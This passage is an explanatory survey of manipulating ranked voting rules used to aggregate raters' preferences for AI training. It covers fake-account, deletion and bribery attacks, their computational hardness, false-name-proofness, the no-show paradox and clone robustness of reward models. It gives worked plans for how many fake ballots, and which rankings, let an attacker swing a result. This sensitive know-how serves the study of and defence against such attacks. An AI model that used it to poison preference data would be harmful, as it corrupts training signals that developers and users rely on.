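A collector can use these algorithms too. Gaspers and colleagues point out that the algorithms can determine when enough votes have arrived to declare a winner, by checking whether the missing ballots could still change the result. A collector can similarly compute how many fake accounts each losing answer would have needed to win. The result deserves less trust if a losing answer needed only three more accounts than if it needed three hundred.

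### Do the accounts need different ballots?

Menton and Singh wrote that manipulators who want a shared victory can always cast identical ballots, but that those who want a sole victory sometimes have to vote differently. Hemaspaandra and colleagues repeated this in the 2014 revision of their paper, and warned that the insight behind identical ballots was "potentially fragile". Müller and Kosub's construction contradicts the claim about sole victories, because it always gives every manipulator the same ballot, whichever kind of victory they want.

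Menton and Singh support theirs with an informal example that gives a few margins but no ballots. Two manipulators want p to win alone, but p has a strong rival, a. Whatever the manipulators do, every candidate except d can at best tie with a, so they plan to use d to eliminate a. One manipulator must therefore rank b above c and the other c above b, to keep the margin between b and c unchanged.

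The plan can't make p the sole winner in this example, whether or not the two ballots are identical, because p can at best tie with a. Parkes and Xia prove that a sole winner under Schulze's method must have a strictly stronger path to every rival than the rival has back. The same conclusion follows from Schulze's proof that knocking out is transitive. If p knocks out d and d knocks out a, then p knocks out a, which the example rules out.

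Müller and Kosub's proof is sound, and it does not require the manipulators to cast different ballots. They show that when the ballots are identical, c's path to each rival x has a strength of at least U(x), while every path from x back to c is weaker than U(x).

The 2013 proof by Gaspers and colleagues gives the same answer, although they stated it only for shared victories. They take any successful set of manipulators' ballots and replace each one with the same ranking. This ranking puts c first, lists the candidates along c's strongest paths in the order the paths reach them, and places rivals with stronger paths back to c higher. They prove that the replacement never weakens c's strongest path to a rival and never strengthens a rival's path back. If c was strictly ahead of every rival before the replacement, it therefore still is afterwards.

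They may have missed this because they handled the sole-winner case differently. They proved that M manipulators can make c the sole winner exactly when M − 1 can make c share first place. The M − 1 ballots can be identical, but the proof constructs the last one separately and doesn't ensure that it matches the others. Their result does show that turning a shared victory into a sole one takes exactly one more account. In the election of eight, c needs one account to share first place and two to win alone. In the four-candidate election, c needs two and three.

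Identical ballots are less work for an attacker, who can use one ranking for every account. They may also make the accounts easier to recognise, although honest raters who rank three answers will often submit identical ballots too, because only six rankings are possible.

### A number of accounts that always suffices

Under any Condorcet rule, an attacker with enough accounts needs no algorithm to work out how to vote. If the attacker supports candidate p, each extra ballot with p in first place reduces every rival's margin over p by 1. If L is the largest margin by which any rival beats p, then after L + 1 such ballots p beats every rival head to head and is the Condorcet winner. Every Condorcet rule, including Schulze's method, ranked pairs and Copeland's rule, then elects p.

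In the election of eight, c's worst defeat is against b, by 4, so the bound is five ballots. Two were enough under Schulze's method, but only with the right ranking. If the attacker submits c > b > a twice, b becomes the sole winner, because the ballots weaken a's victory over b, which c needed for its path to b. Four such ballots produce a tie between b and c, and a fifth makes c the sole winner. With five ballots, the order below c doesn't matter, so the attacker could vary the order of a and b to make the accounts look like different people.

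The attacker doesn't need to know the honest ballots either. p stays the Condorcet winner when more ballots rank it first, so a rough estimate of L is enough, and an overestimate only wastes accounts. An attacker who uses Müller and Kosub's algorithm to get by with fewer accounts needs the exact margins, because a ballot based on wrong margins can elect another candidate, as c > b > a does here.

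The number of fake accounts in the bound depends on how divided the honest raters are. Suppose 1,000 raters rank the answers, 540 of them put x above p, and no other answer does better against p. Then L is 540 − 460 = 80, and 81 fake accounts make p win, about 7.5% of the total after the attack. If all 1,000 raters put x above p, the attacker may need 1,001 accounts. The bound grows with the margin against p rather than with the number of raters. If 10,000 raters chose between two answers by tossing coins, the margin would typically be around 100.

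If the honest ballots have a Condorcet winner, w, an attacker also needs a minimum number of fake ballots to change the result. Each fake ballot can reduce any of w's margins by at most 1, so w stays the Condorcet winner as long as the number of fake ballots is smaller than w's narrowest margin. If w beats every other answer by at least 200 votes, an attacker with 199 accounts can't change the result under any Condorcet rule. A faster computer wouldn't help the attacker, because this protection comes from the size of the majority.

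### Ranked pairs

Coalitional manipulation is NP-hard for ranked pairs. Xia and four colleagues proved this in 2009 for making a candidate win, and Parkes and Xia added the case of preventing a win. The results hold for any fixed number of manipulators, so the problem can be hard even for somebody with a single fake account, unlike under Schulze's method.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues show that if manipulators can get a candidate elected under ranked pairs, they can do so with ballots that all rank that candidate first. This follows because ranked pairs is monotonic, meaning that moving the winner up on a ballot never makes the winner lose. The hard part is therefore choosing the order of the other candidates.

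That order matters only to an attacker with too few accounts to reach the bound. With L + 1 ballots, p wins under both ranked pairs and Schulze's method, whatever the rest of the ballots contain. The hardness therefore protects only against an attacker who has to limit the number of accounts, and how much protection it gives depends on what accounts cost.

An attack on ranked pairs doesn't necessarily take more accounts either. In the election of eight, the same two copies of c > a > b elect c, because ranked pairs accepts c's victory over a and a's victory over b before it considers b's victory over c. In the four-candidate election, ranked pairs elects d from the honest ballots, but adding two copies of c > b > d > a makes c win under any tie-breaking order. Schulze's method requires three accounts for the same result, and the general bound is nine. In elections this small, anyone can find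 the best ballots under any rule by trying them all.

Giving the manipulators' ballots unequal weights makes an attack on ranked pairs harder to plan. Hemaspaandra and colleagues prove that planning one is then NP-complete with five or more candidates, but takes polynomial time with four or fewer. For Schulze's method, Müller and Kosub's algorithm handles unequal weights with any number of candidates. The bound still applies to both rules if the number of fake ballots is replaced by their total weight.

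The hardness of ranked pairs can also hinder the defender. A collector can quickly compute exactly how many fake accounts would have changed a result under Schulze's method, but no known algorithm does this quickly for every ranked pairs election. This hardness, too, concerns only the worst case. Parkes and Xia cite earlier work in which Xia and Conitzer showed that, for any "reasonable" rule, including both of these, manipulators can tell with high probability whether they will succeed from their number alone.

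### Where the control theorems do apply

The theorems on adding voters apply to somebody who can choose which real people take part but can't tell them how to rank the answers. For example, a company might predict applicants' rankings from their earlier work and invite only those who together would make its preferred answer win. The same applies to somebody who recruits acquaintances who insist on giving their honest opinions, and to the organiser of the get-out-the-vote drive that Maushagen and colleagues mention. In each case, the available ballots may help the favoured answer against one rival and hurt it against another, and choosing the best combination can be hard.

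An organiser could also choose which raters' existing ballots go into the final data, for example after a project has collected judgements in several rounds. Adding ballots this way is control by adding voters, and removing them is control by deleting voters. The hardness results for Schulze's method and ranked pairs apply to both, provided the organiser doesn't change any ballot. An organiser who also invents raters can write their ballots, and so is in the same position as any other owner of fake accounts.

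An attacker who buys or hijacks existing accounts faces a third problem, which voting theorists call bribery. The attacker chooses a limited number of existing ballots and rewrites them. Parkes and Xia proved that planning this is NP-hard under Schulze's method. Xia had earlier proved the same for ranked pairs with certain tie-breaking orders, even when the attacker may change only one ballot. Under Schulze's method, much of the difficulty lies in choosing whose ballots to replace. Once that choice is fixed, filling in the new ballots is coalitional manipulation again, which is easy. An attacker who controls more than half of the accounts doesn't have to choose carefully, since ranking p first on all of them makes p the Condorcet winner.

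## Does the hardness survive when there are only a few answers to rank?

The hardness mostly disappears when there are only a few answers to rank. The proofs that removing raters or splitting them into groups is NP-hard use elections with a separate candidate for every element or clause of a puzzle, and the puzzle is only hard if it is large. A prompt with three or four answers gives the attacker a much smaller problem, however many raters there are.

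### Counting ballots instead of raters

Two raters who submit the same ranking are interchangeable, so an attacker only has to decide how many ballots of each kind to remove. There are m! ways to rank m answers, so a deletion plan is a list of 2 whole numbers for two answers, 6 for three and 24 for four. In the eight-voter election, where the three blocs have 3, 3 and 2 voters, there are 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 plans, compared with 256 sets of individual voters.

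With two answers, every Condorcet rule is a majority vote, so the attacker can plan the attack with simple arithmetic. If 540 of 1,000 raters prefer x to y, the attacker has to delete 80 of those 540 for a tie and 81 to make y win. Partitioning the raters can't help y, because x has a majority in at least one group however they are split, so x reaches the final and wins it.

### The deletion problem for three answers

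With three answers, there are three margins to keep track of. Each ballot adds 1 to a margin or subtracts 1 from it:

| Ballot | a over b | b over c | c over a |
|---|---|---|---|
| a > b > c | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| a > c > b | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| b > a > c | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| b > c > a | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| c > a > b | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| c > b > a | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The unknowns are six whole numbers, one for each row. None may be negative or larger than the number of such ballots, and their sum may be at most k. Write X, Y and Z for the margins of a over b, b over c and c over a after the deletions. Each is its starting value minus the contributions of the deleted ballots. Under Schulze's method, c is the sole winner in exactly three situations:

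1. c beats both rivals: Z ≥ 1 and Y ≤ −1.
2. b beats or ties with c, but c has a stronger path to b through a: Y ≥ 0, Z ≥ Y + 1 and X ≥ Y + 1.
3. a beats or ties with c, but c has a stronger path to a through b: Z ≤ 0, Y ≤ Z − 1 and X ≤ Z − 1.

Each situation gives an integer program, which is a set of linear inequalities to satisfy with whole numbers. The attack is possible if at least one of the three programs has a solution.

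The election of eight is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the attacker deletes x of the a > b > c ballots, y of the b > c > a ballots and z of the c > a > b ballots. The margins become X = 2 − x + y − z, Y = 4 − x − y + z and Z = 2 + x − y − z. In the second situation, the inequalities reduce to x ≥ z + 2 and y ≥ z + 2, so the attacker needs at least four deletions, two from each of the larger blocs. The first situation takes at least five. The third is impossible because it would take at least three deletions from the c > a > b bloc, which has only two voters. So c needs four deletions to win alone.

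If every bloc were a thousand times larger, the same inequalities would give x ≥ z + 1,001 and y ≥ z + 1,001, and the attacker would have to delete 2,002 of 8,000 ballots. The number of ways to pick 2,002 ballots out of 8,000 has more than 1,900 digits, but the attacker doesn't have to check them one by one.

### The method for any number of answers

Hemaspaandra and colleagues extended this kind of reasoning to any number of candidates. They proved that bribing, adding, deleting and partitioning voters are all fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates, under both Schulze's method and ranked pairs. This means that for each problem, some algorithm takes at most f(m) × Iᶜ steps, where m is the number of candidates, I is the size of the input and c is a constant. f may grow very fast with m, but c is the same for every m.

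Trying every deletion plan doesn't meet this definition. If there are plenty of ballots of each kind, the number of plans that delete at most k ballots grows roughly as k⁶ for three answers and k²⁴ for four. For k = 100, a computer can check the roughly 1.7 billion plans for three answers, but not the roughly 3 × 10²⁵ plans for four.

Lenstra proved in 1983 that integer programs can be solved in polynomial time when the number of unknowns is fixed. Schulze's method is difficult to express in linear inequalities because it takes maximums and minimums over many paths. For Copeland's rule, earlier researchers had written one integer program for each possible table of who beats whom. Schulze's method also depends on which victories are larger. Going through every possible set of margins would work, but the number of sets grows with the number of voters.

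Hemaspaandra and colleagues found something in between. Their patterns record which margins are larger than which, without the values, so the number of patterns depends only on the number of candidates. For Schulze's method, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Take a pattern that explains why certain candidates win. For each winner x and each other candidate y, it specifies a strong path from x to y. On every path from y back to x, it marks a weak link that is no stronger than any link of the strong path. For each loser, it specifies a rival with a strong path to that loser, and marks a strictly weaker link on every path back.
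2. Skip the pattern if it doesn't give the attacker the desired result.
3. Turn each comparison between two margins into an inequality. This inequality is linear, because each deleted ballot changes a margin by exactly 1. Add the limits on how many ballots of each kind exist and how many the attacker may delete.
4. Use Lenstra's algorithm to look for whole numbers that satisfy all the inequalities. A solution is a working deletion plan. If no pattern has one, the attack is impossible.

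For adding voters, the unknowns are how many ballots of each kind to take from the pool. Partition requires two patterns at a time, one for each group. Bribery has one unknown for each pairing of an old ranking with a new one, or 36 for three answers and 576 for four. For ranked pairs, a pattern records which answer wins each head-to-head contest and the order in which the rule processes the contests.

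The NP-hard problem that an attacker with fake accounts faces under ranked pairs is also fixed-parameter tractable. Hemaspaandra and colleagues show that, with at most four answers, if any set of fake ballots works, then so does a set of identical ballots that rank the attacker's favourite first. The attacker therefore has only two ballots to try when there are three answers, and six when there are four.

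### Where the bounds become impractical

Hemaspaandra and colleagues say that the constant is too large for their bribery algorithm to be practical. An appendix describes a simpler kind of pattern, a table that records, for every two margins, which is larger or whether they are equal. There are at most 3 to the power (p² − p)/2 such tables, where p = m(m − 1) is the number of ordered pairs of candidates.

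This bound is much too high, because it ignores that the margin of b over a is minus the margin of a over b. It is enough to know the sign of one margin for each pair of candidates, and how these margins compare in absolute size. Counting only the patterns that can occur, ties included, gives the last column of this table:

| Answers | Kinds of ballot | Published bound on patterns | Patterns that can occur |
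|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 14 million | 147 |
| 4 | 24 | 3 × 10³¹ | 423,857 |
| 5 | 120 | 4.5 × 10⁹⁰ | 150 billion |
| 6 | 720 | 3.5 × 10²⁰⁷ | 10¹⁹ |

With four answers, an attacker would have to solve at most 423,857 integer programs with 24 unknowns each, which a computer can realistically do. With five answers, checking every pattern is no longer practical. For partition, this is already impractical with four answers, because there are about 180 billion pairs of patterns.

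These limits apply to one method, and an attacker may have better ones. Knop, Koutecký and Mnich (2018), in *Voting and Bribing in Single-Exponential Time*, describe algorithms based on Lenstra's theorem as often double-exponential in the number of candidates, m, and so impractical even for very few. For several other rules, including Copeland's, they reduced the growth to 2 to the power O(m⁶ log m). They also let each voter have a different price, which fits an attacker who finds some raters harder to remove than others. They don't cover Schulze's method. Even their improved bound is a poor guide to real running times. If the hidden constant is 1, the bound allows about 2¹¹⁵⁵ steps for three candidates, yet the election of eight can be solved by hand in that case.

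An attacker who doesn't need the smallest plan can aim only for the first of the three situations above, in which the favourite beats every rival head to head. This needs no patterns. Only the answers a ballot places above the favourite matter, so there are 2ᵐ⁻¹ kinds of ballot instead of m!. With ten answers, there are 512 kinds rather than 3.6 million, and nine inequalities, one for each rival. Such a plan works under every Condorcet rule, but it may delete more ballots than necessary. In the election of eight, it takes five deletions instead of four. Finding the smallest plan of this sort is still NP-hard when the number of answers is unlimited.

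Having few raters also makes the attack easy to plan. With 20 raters, there are about a million sets of raters to consider deleting, and a computer can try them all even if each rater ranked fifty answers. Planning the attack can therefore be hard only when there are both many answers and many raters.

A small limit on the number of deletions doesn't help the attacker in the same way. Hemaspaandra and colleagues prove that adding or deleting at most k voters to make a candidate win is W[2]-hard under Schulze's method when k is the parameter. Researchers think such problems are very unlikely to be fixed-parameter tractable. There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose 5 raters out of 10,000, and the attacker may have to check most of them when there are many answers.

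### Raters with different weights

Hardness can return with as few as three answers if some raters' votes count more than others'. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra proved in *Weighted Electoral Control* (2013) that controlling an election by adding or by deleting weighted voters is NP-hard under Condorcet rules for any fixed number of candidates that is at least three.

The plain Condorcet rule shows why. Suppose p beats a by W + 1 and loses to b by W − 1, and everyone in the pool ranks a > p > b. Each unit of added weight moves both of these margins down by one, so p wins only if the chair adds voters whose weights sum to exactly W. Deciding whether some numbers in a list add up to a given total is NP-complete.

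However, that problem is only hard when the weights are very large. Hemaspaandra and colleagues also show that control stays fixed-parameter tractable if the number of candidates and the number of different weights are both small. If a collector sorts raters into three levels of trust, the deletion problem for three answers has 18 unknowns instead of six. A collector would have to give almost every rater a different, very precise weight to create hard cases, and even then most cases might be easy.

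### Worst cases and typical cases

A problem can be NP-hard whether hard elections are common or rare. *Control Complexity in Bucklin, Fallback, and Plurality Voting* (Rothe and Schend, 2018) describes the first experiments on NP-hard control problems, which date from 2012. The experiments covered plurality and two rules that are more resistant to control, Bucklin and fallback voting. Bucklin voting counts voters' first choices, then their top two, and so on until some candidate has a majority. Fallback voting does the same but lets voters leave out candidates they don't approve of.

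Rothe and Schend tested 18 types of control each for Bucklin and fallback voting, and 14 for plurality. They left out attacks on voters for which a fast algorithm was already known. In some of their random elections, every ranking was equally likely and voters ranked independently. Others were meant to represent a society with two mainstream opinions, so many voters had similar rankings. They concluded that NP-hard control problems can often be solved effectively in practice.

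The evidence for Schulze's method is indirect, because none of the three is a Condorcet rule. Random elections of the first kind also tend to be close, so an attacker may need to change only a few votes. If raters mostly agreed, the attacker would have to delete more ballots. *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (2025), a paper on two parliamentary voting procedures, cites several experimental studies in which many hard election problems were often solved efficiently on practical instances.

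### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

The Exponential Time Hypothesis made NP-hardness look like stronger protection than it does now, until the hypothesis was refuted in October 2026. Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced it in 1999. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2ᶜⁿ steps for the worst formulas with n variables, where c > 0 is a fixed constant.

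Together with the hypothesis, a hardness proof could therefore give a much stronger result. For example, Menton and Singh's proof for partition uses only a few voters per variable of the formula. If the proof is complete, the hypothesis would have implied that planning a partition attack takes time exponential in the number of voters in the worst case, but the hypothesis can no longer support that conclusion.

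*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, describes an OpenAI algorithm that solves 3-SAT in 2^O(n log log n / √log n) steps, ignoring a polynomial factor, where n is the number of variables. The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. With base-2 logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, it equals n at 65,536 variables and doesn't fall to half of n until 2²⁵⁶ variables. Anthropic independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Its paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, and the result has a computer-checked proof.

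The NP-hardness results still stand, and P versus NP is still open. In December, Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he still believes P and NP differ and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. The exponential lower bounds have lost their support, but according to Computational Complexity they may still be true. One argument that W[2]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable has also lost its support. The hypothesis implied that finding k people in a network who all know each other essentially requires trying every group of k, and if that search is intractable, so are all W[2]-hard problems. They may still be intractable, but the hypothesis can no longer be used to show it.

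The new algorithm is impractical and applies only to 3-SAT and its close relatives. Many other NP problems are no faster to solve than before, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The obvious translation of a deletion problem does this, since it needs extra variables to count the votes for every pair of candidates. Fortnow also predicts, in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the technique that practical 3-SAT programs already use. An attacker facing a prompt with many answers would use those programs, or similar ones for integer programming, and they can work well on the cases people care about even if P and NP differ.

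## Can any voting rule be immune to both duplicate votes and missing votes?

No voting rule that counts how many people hold each view is immune to both. A rule under which such attacks never pay would protect the result better than computational hardness does. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, look for such rules in settings like online votes, where it is hard to verify who is voting. Their definitions concern rules that always elect exactly one candidate:

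- A rule is false-name-proof if no voter ever gets a better result by submitting extra copies of their own ballot.
- It is strongly false-name-proof if no voter ever gets a better result by submitting extra ballots of any kind.
- It satisfies participation if no voter ever does better by staying away than by voting sincerely.

The participation criterion covers only votes missing because the voters chose to abstain. A collector can still change the result by deleting other people's ballots, even under a rule that satisfies participation, such as majority rule.

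### An exact copy cannot change the result

Suppose a rule is false-name-proof and satisfies participation. Ann votes, and x wins. Then another account submits an exact copy of Ann's ballot, and y wins.

Suppose x wins without an extra account and y wins with it, and the account submits the same ranking as Ann, with no ties. If Ann controls the account, false-name-proofness implies that she doesn't prefer y to x, since otherwise the extra vote would have helped her. If the account belongs to Bob, a different person who shares Ann's ranking, participation implies that he doesn't prefer x to y, since otherwise he would have done better by not voting. Because their shared ranking has no ties, x and y must be the same candidate.

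Bonifacio and Fioravanti use this lemma to prove that it also makes no difference who submits a given ballot. The winner therefore depends only on which rankings occur, not on how many people submit each one. If 999 voters prefer x to y and one prefers y to x, the result must be the same as if one voter preferred x and 999 preferred y.

That excludes majority rule, and also every Condorcet rule, plurality and Borda's rule, because they are all majority votes when there are two candidates. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010) give the smallest example of the problem in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*. If one voter prefers A and two prefer B, the first voter can open two more accounts and win by 3 to 2.

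The rules that remain can take into account which opinions voters submit, but not how many voters submit each one. Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe one for choosing a set of items, such as the sentences to include in a joint statement. Each voter names the set they want. The rule counts each different set once and includes a sentence if it appears in more than half of them. This rule is false-name-proof, and it also satisfies participation as long as whether a voter wants one sentence never depends on which others are in the statement.

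However, an attacker can get around this rule by varying the ballots. Suppose one voter wants only sentence 1, another wants only sentence 2, and a third wants an empty statement. No sentence appears on more than half of the ballots, so the statement stays empty. If the first voter opens two more accounts and asks for sentences 1 and 2 from one and sentences 1 and 3 from the other, sentence 1 appears on three of the five ballots. Sentence 2 appears on two and sentence 3 on one, so the voter gets exactly the statement they wanted. Plain false-name-proofness stops somebody who reloads a web page and clicks the same option again, but not somebody who submits a different ballot from each account.

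### The conflict with neutrality

Bonifacio and Fioravanti also prove that a rule with both properties cannot be neutral, meaning it cannot treat all candidates alike. They show that false-name-proofness and participation together imply anonymity, meaning that the rule treats all voters alike. The result follows because no rule that always elects a single candidate can be both anonymous and neutral for every number of voters.

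The proof of the second step needs only two voters, one who ranks x above y and one who ranks y above x. If x wins, neutrality requires y to win when the two candidates swap names. But swapping the names only exchanges the two voters' ballots, so anonymity requires x to win again.

Majority rule has this problem too, since it needs a way to break ties. So we can learn little about duplicate votes from the impossibility with neutrality alone. For two candidates, anonymity and neutrality conflict only when the number of voters is even, and majority rule has to favour one candidate only when the vote is tied.

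The lemma makes the conflict much worse. Under a rule that ignores copies, a vote of 999 to 1 has the same result as a vote of 1 to 1. The tie-break therefore acts as a fixed default in every two-candidate election, and only a unanimous vote could override it.

### Rules that use a lottery

A rule can be anonymous and neutral if it breaks ties at random. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, determined exactly which anonymous and neutral lotteries satisfy both participation and strong false-name-proofness. They all work as follows:

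1. With some fixed probability k, which can be anything from 0 to 1, elect a candidate at random without looking at the ballots.
2. Otherwise, draw two candidates at random. If every voter prefers the same one of the two, elect that candidate. If not, flip a fair coin between them.

The ballots matter most when k is 0. In that case, if 99 voters prefer x to y and one prefers y, each option wins with 50% probability because the voters are not unanimous. If the last voter had agreed, x would have been certain to win. A single fake account can therefore cancel the judgement of 99 honest raters, though a second would have no further effect.

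Conitzer and Yokoo explain why nobody gains from extra accounts under this rule. If nobody else has voted for x, a voter who prefers y can elect y with one vote. If x and y both have votes from others, a coin toss decides the winner regardless of what this voter does. If others have voted only for x, one vote for y forces a coin toss, and more votes can't improve on that.

With more candidates, the rule performs badly even if everybody agrees. In the next table, 99 voters rank four candidates a > b > c > d, and k is again 0. Each row gives the candidates' chances of winning for a different ballot from the hundredth voter:

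| Last voter's ballot | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a > b > c > d | 6/12 | 4/12 | 2/12 | 0 |
| b > a > c > d | 5/12 | 5/12 | 2/12 | 0 |
| d > c > b > a | 3/12 | 3/12 | 3/12 | 3/12 |

A candidate whom every voter ranks first wins with probability only 2/m when there are m candidates, because the lottery often draws two others. That is 50% for four candidates and 20% for ten. A single voter who reverses everyone else's ranking makes all the candidates equally likely to win.

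Other lotteries seem fairer but reward extra accounts. For example, if the rule picks one ballot at random and elects its first choice, every extra account gives its owner another chance of being picked. Conitzer and Yokoo point out that assuming voters have only certain kinds of preferences is unlikely to help either, because the result is already this bad with two candidates. Preference data usually has two candidates, since a rater compares two answers. Rules that favour a status quo avoid some of these problems, as do rules that charge for extra votes, which Wagman and Conitzer (2008) studied in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*.

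### Condorcet rules can punish people for voting

With four or more candidates, a Condorcet rule cannot satisfy participation even if it gives up false-name-proofness. In 1983 Fishburn and Brams noticed that under the single transferable vote, another ranking method, a voter can sometimes get a better result by not voting, which they called the no-show paradox. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every Condorcet rule that always elects one candidate has the same fault if there are at least four candidates and 25 voters.

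Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016) showed in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* that, with four candidates, no Condorcet rule can avoid the paradox once there are 12 or more voters. They translated the question into a huge logical formula and gave it to a SAT solver, a program that checks whether such a formula can be made true. For up to 11 voters, the solver constructed a Condorcet rule that avoids the paradox, written as a table with 1,204,215 entries.

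The solver's output led to a proof short enough to follow by hand. It starts with ten voters. Two rank the candidates a > b > d > c, three rank them b > d > c > a, three rank them c > a > b > d, and two rank them d > c > a > b. Suppose a Condorcet rule satisfies participation and elects a or b here. (If it elects c or d, the same argument works with a and d exchanged and b and c exchanged.)

1. Add two a > b > c > d voters. The winner must still be a or b, because otherwise they should have stayed away.
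2. Suppose the winner is now a. The b > d > c > a voters rank a last, so a must still win if two of them leave, since any other result would mean they gained by leaving. Then add a voter who ranks the candidates a > c > d > b. This voter's favourite was already winning, so a must win again. But c now beats every other candidate by 1 and is the Condorcet winner.
3. Suppose instead that the winner after step 1 is b. Remove one d > c > a > b voter, who ranks b last, and then two c > a > b > d voters. The winner must now be b or d.
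4. If it is b, add two b > a > c > d voters. Then b must still win, but a is the Condorcet winner.
5. If it is d, remove one a > b > c > d voter and add three d > c > b > a voters. Then d must still win, but b is the Condorcet winner.

Every case ends in a contradiction, so no such rule exists. Allowing ties helps only a little. The paradox is unavoidable with 17 or more voters if they judge a tie by the best of the tied candidates, and with 14 or more if they judge it by the worst.

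If raters rank at most three answers, Schulze's method with a fixed tie-breaking order satisfies participation, meaning that no rater gets a worse result by submitting a sincere ranking than by abstaining. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024) note in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* that, with three candidates, Schulze's method always elects the same candidates as MinMax, an older rule that elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. Moulin had already proved that MinMax with a fixed tie-breaking order satisfies participation in this case. Copeland's rule fails participation even with three candidates.

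### When a duplicate backfires

The ten ballots from the proof also lead to an election in which Schulze's method violates participation. Add two d > c > b > a voters, which makes twelve in total. Under Schulze's method b wins. The next table gives the winner after some number of a > b > c > d ballots arrive:

| a > b > c > d ballots | c's strongest path to b | b's strongest path to c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
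| 0 | 2 | 4 | b |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | b |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | b and c tie |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | c |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | c |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | a and c tie |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | a |

Voters who submit this ballot prefer b to c, but the second and third copies change the winner from b to c. At first, c's strongest path to b runs through a, and b's strongest path to c runs through d. Each new copy ranks a above b, which strengthens c's path, and c above d, which weakens b's path.

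If these ballots come from different people, one of them would do better to abstain, whatever the tie-breaking order. The second voter changes the winner from b to c by voting if the order favours c over b, and the third voter does so if it favours b over c.

The ballots could also all belong to one person. If this person votes once, they get b, their second choice, but if they submit the same sincere ballot from two more accounts, they get c, their third choice. Duplicating a sincere ballot can therefore harm the attacker, though it doesn't always, since six copies elect their favourite, a. A more careful attacker can make a the sole winner with only four accounts by submitting a > b > d > c from each, because this ballot strengthens every link of a's path through b and d to c.

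Under Schulze's method, some extra ballot can always keep the current winner in first place, so abstaining may give a rater a better result than a sincere ballot, but not a better result than the best ballot they could cast. Violations of participation therefore mainly hurt honest raters, who don't know that their sincere ranking could work against them, and attackers who don't calculate how their ballots will affect the result.

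Some voting theorists think participation is too strong a requirement. Holliday and Pacuit (2021), in *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting*, point out that a new voter who ranks b above c may rank another candidate above b, which can hurt b more than c when there is a majority cycle. That happens in the table, where the ballots strengthen a's victory over b while c still beats a. They consider positive involvement a better test. It requires that if x is among the winners, adding a voter who ranks x first never makes x lose. Many Condorcet rules violate this too, but instant runoff satisfies it.

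### How often abstaining pays

Brandt, Hofbauer and Strobel (2019), in *Exploring the No-Show Paradox for Condorcet Extensions*, measured how often at least one voter would gain by staying away. They covered six Condorcet rules, using random elections of five kinds and a million elections for most combinations of settings. Schulze's method was not among the six, but MinMax and Copeland's rule were. The table gives the highest rate they found for any number of voters:

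| Rule and type of election | 4 candidates | 30 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| MinMax, every ranking equally likely | 1.0% | 28.0% |
| MinMax, voters with similar rankings | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| Copeland, every ranking equally likely | 7.0% | 31.2% |
| Copeland, voters with similar rankings | 4.1% | 6.3% |

For four candidates, these peaks occur in elections with 10 to 30 voters. For any fixed number of candidates, the rate falls towards zero as the number of voters grows, because one ballot rarely decides a large election. A public collection of 315 sets of ballots, mostly from real elections, includes four in which a voter could have gained by abstaining under at least one of the six rules. None of the 315 allowed this under MinMax.

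MinMax is the best available guide to Schulze's method, since the two rules almost always agree. The figures for MinMax still don't apply exactly to Schulze's method, because the rules disagree only when there is a cycle, which is also when a voter can gain by abstaining. If the ballots cast have a Condorcet winner w, no single voter can gain by abstaining under either rule. After the voter leaves, w still beats every candidate that the voter prefers to w, and at worst ties with the others. Under Schulze's method, any path back to w then has a strength of at most 0, so none of the preferred candidates can win.

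Raters who rank three or four answers to a prompt so have little reason to worry that a sincere ballot will backfire. The risk is greater when they rank thirty answers, especially if their opinions differ widely. Holliday and Pacuit warn that low overall rates can be misleading, because in most elections every reasonable rule gives the same winner and one ballot rarely matters. They suggest counting only elections in which the compared rules give different winners, and dividing the number of backfires by the number of times a single voter makes any candidate lose. Measured this way, under some rules the candidate who loses because of a single voter is often that voter's own favourite.

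### Copies of answers are a different problem

Schulze's method has a property called independence of clones, which applies to duplicate candidates, not duplicate voters. If someone adds a candidate so similar to an existing one that every voter ranks the two next to each other, the copy can't help or hurt the other candidates. In the election of eight, adding a copy of c directly below c on every ballot leaves a and b tied for first place, but adding a copy of one a > b > c voter makes a the sole winner.

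Independence of clones is still useful for preference data, because language models often produce near-duplicate answers. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard way of fitting a reward model can give very different scores when somebody adds a near-duplicate answer. With enough comparisons of every pair, the fitted scores rank the answers by their average win rate against the others, which is essentially Borda's rule.

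Suppose 60% of raters prefer x to y, 60% prefer x to z, and 75% prefer y to z. The average win rate is 60% for x and 57.5% for y, so the reward model scores x highest. Adding a near-copy of z leaves x's average at 60% but gives y another weak opponent, which raises y's average to 63.3%. The reward model now scores y highest, although no rater has changed their mind. Schulze's method elects x both times, because x beats every other answer head to head.

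Procaccia and colleagues propose correcting this by giving less weight to answers that resemble others. They represent each answer as a point in space, with similar answers close together. An answer's weight is the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other answer in the data, so a near-copy takes most of its weight from the original. They prove that adding a copy changes the reward scores by an arbitrarily small amount if the copy is close enough to the original.

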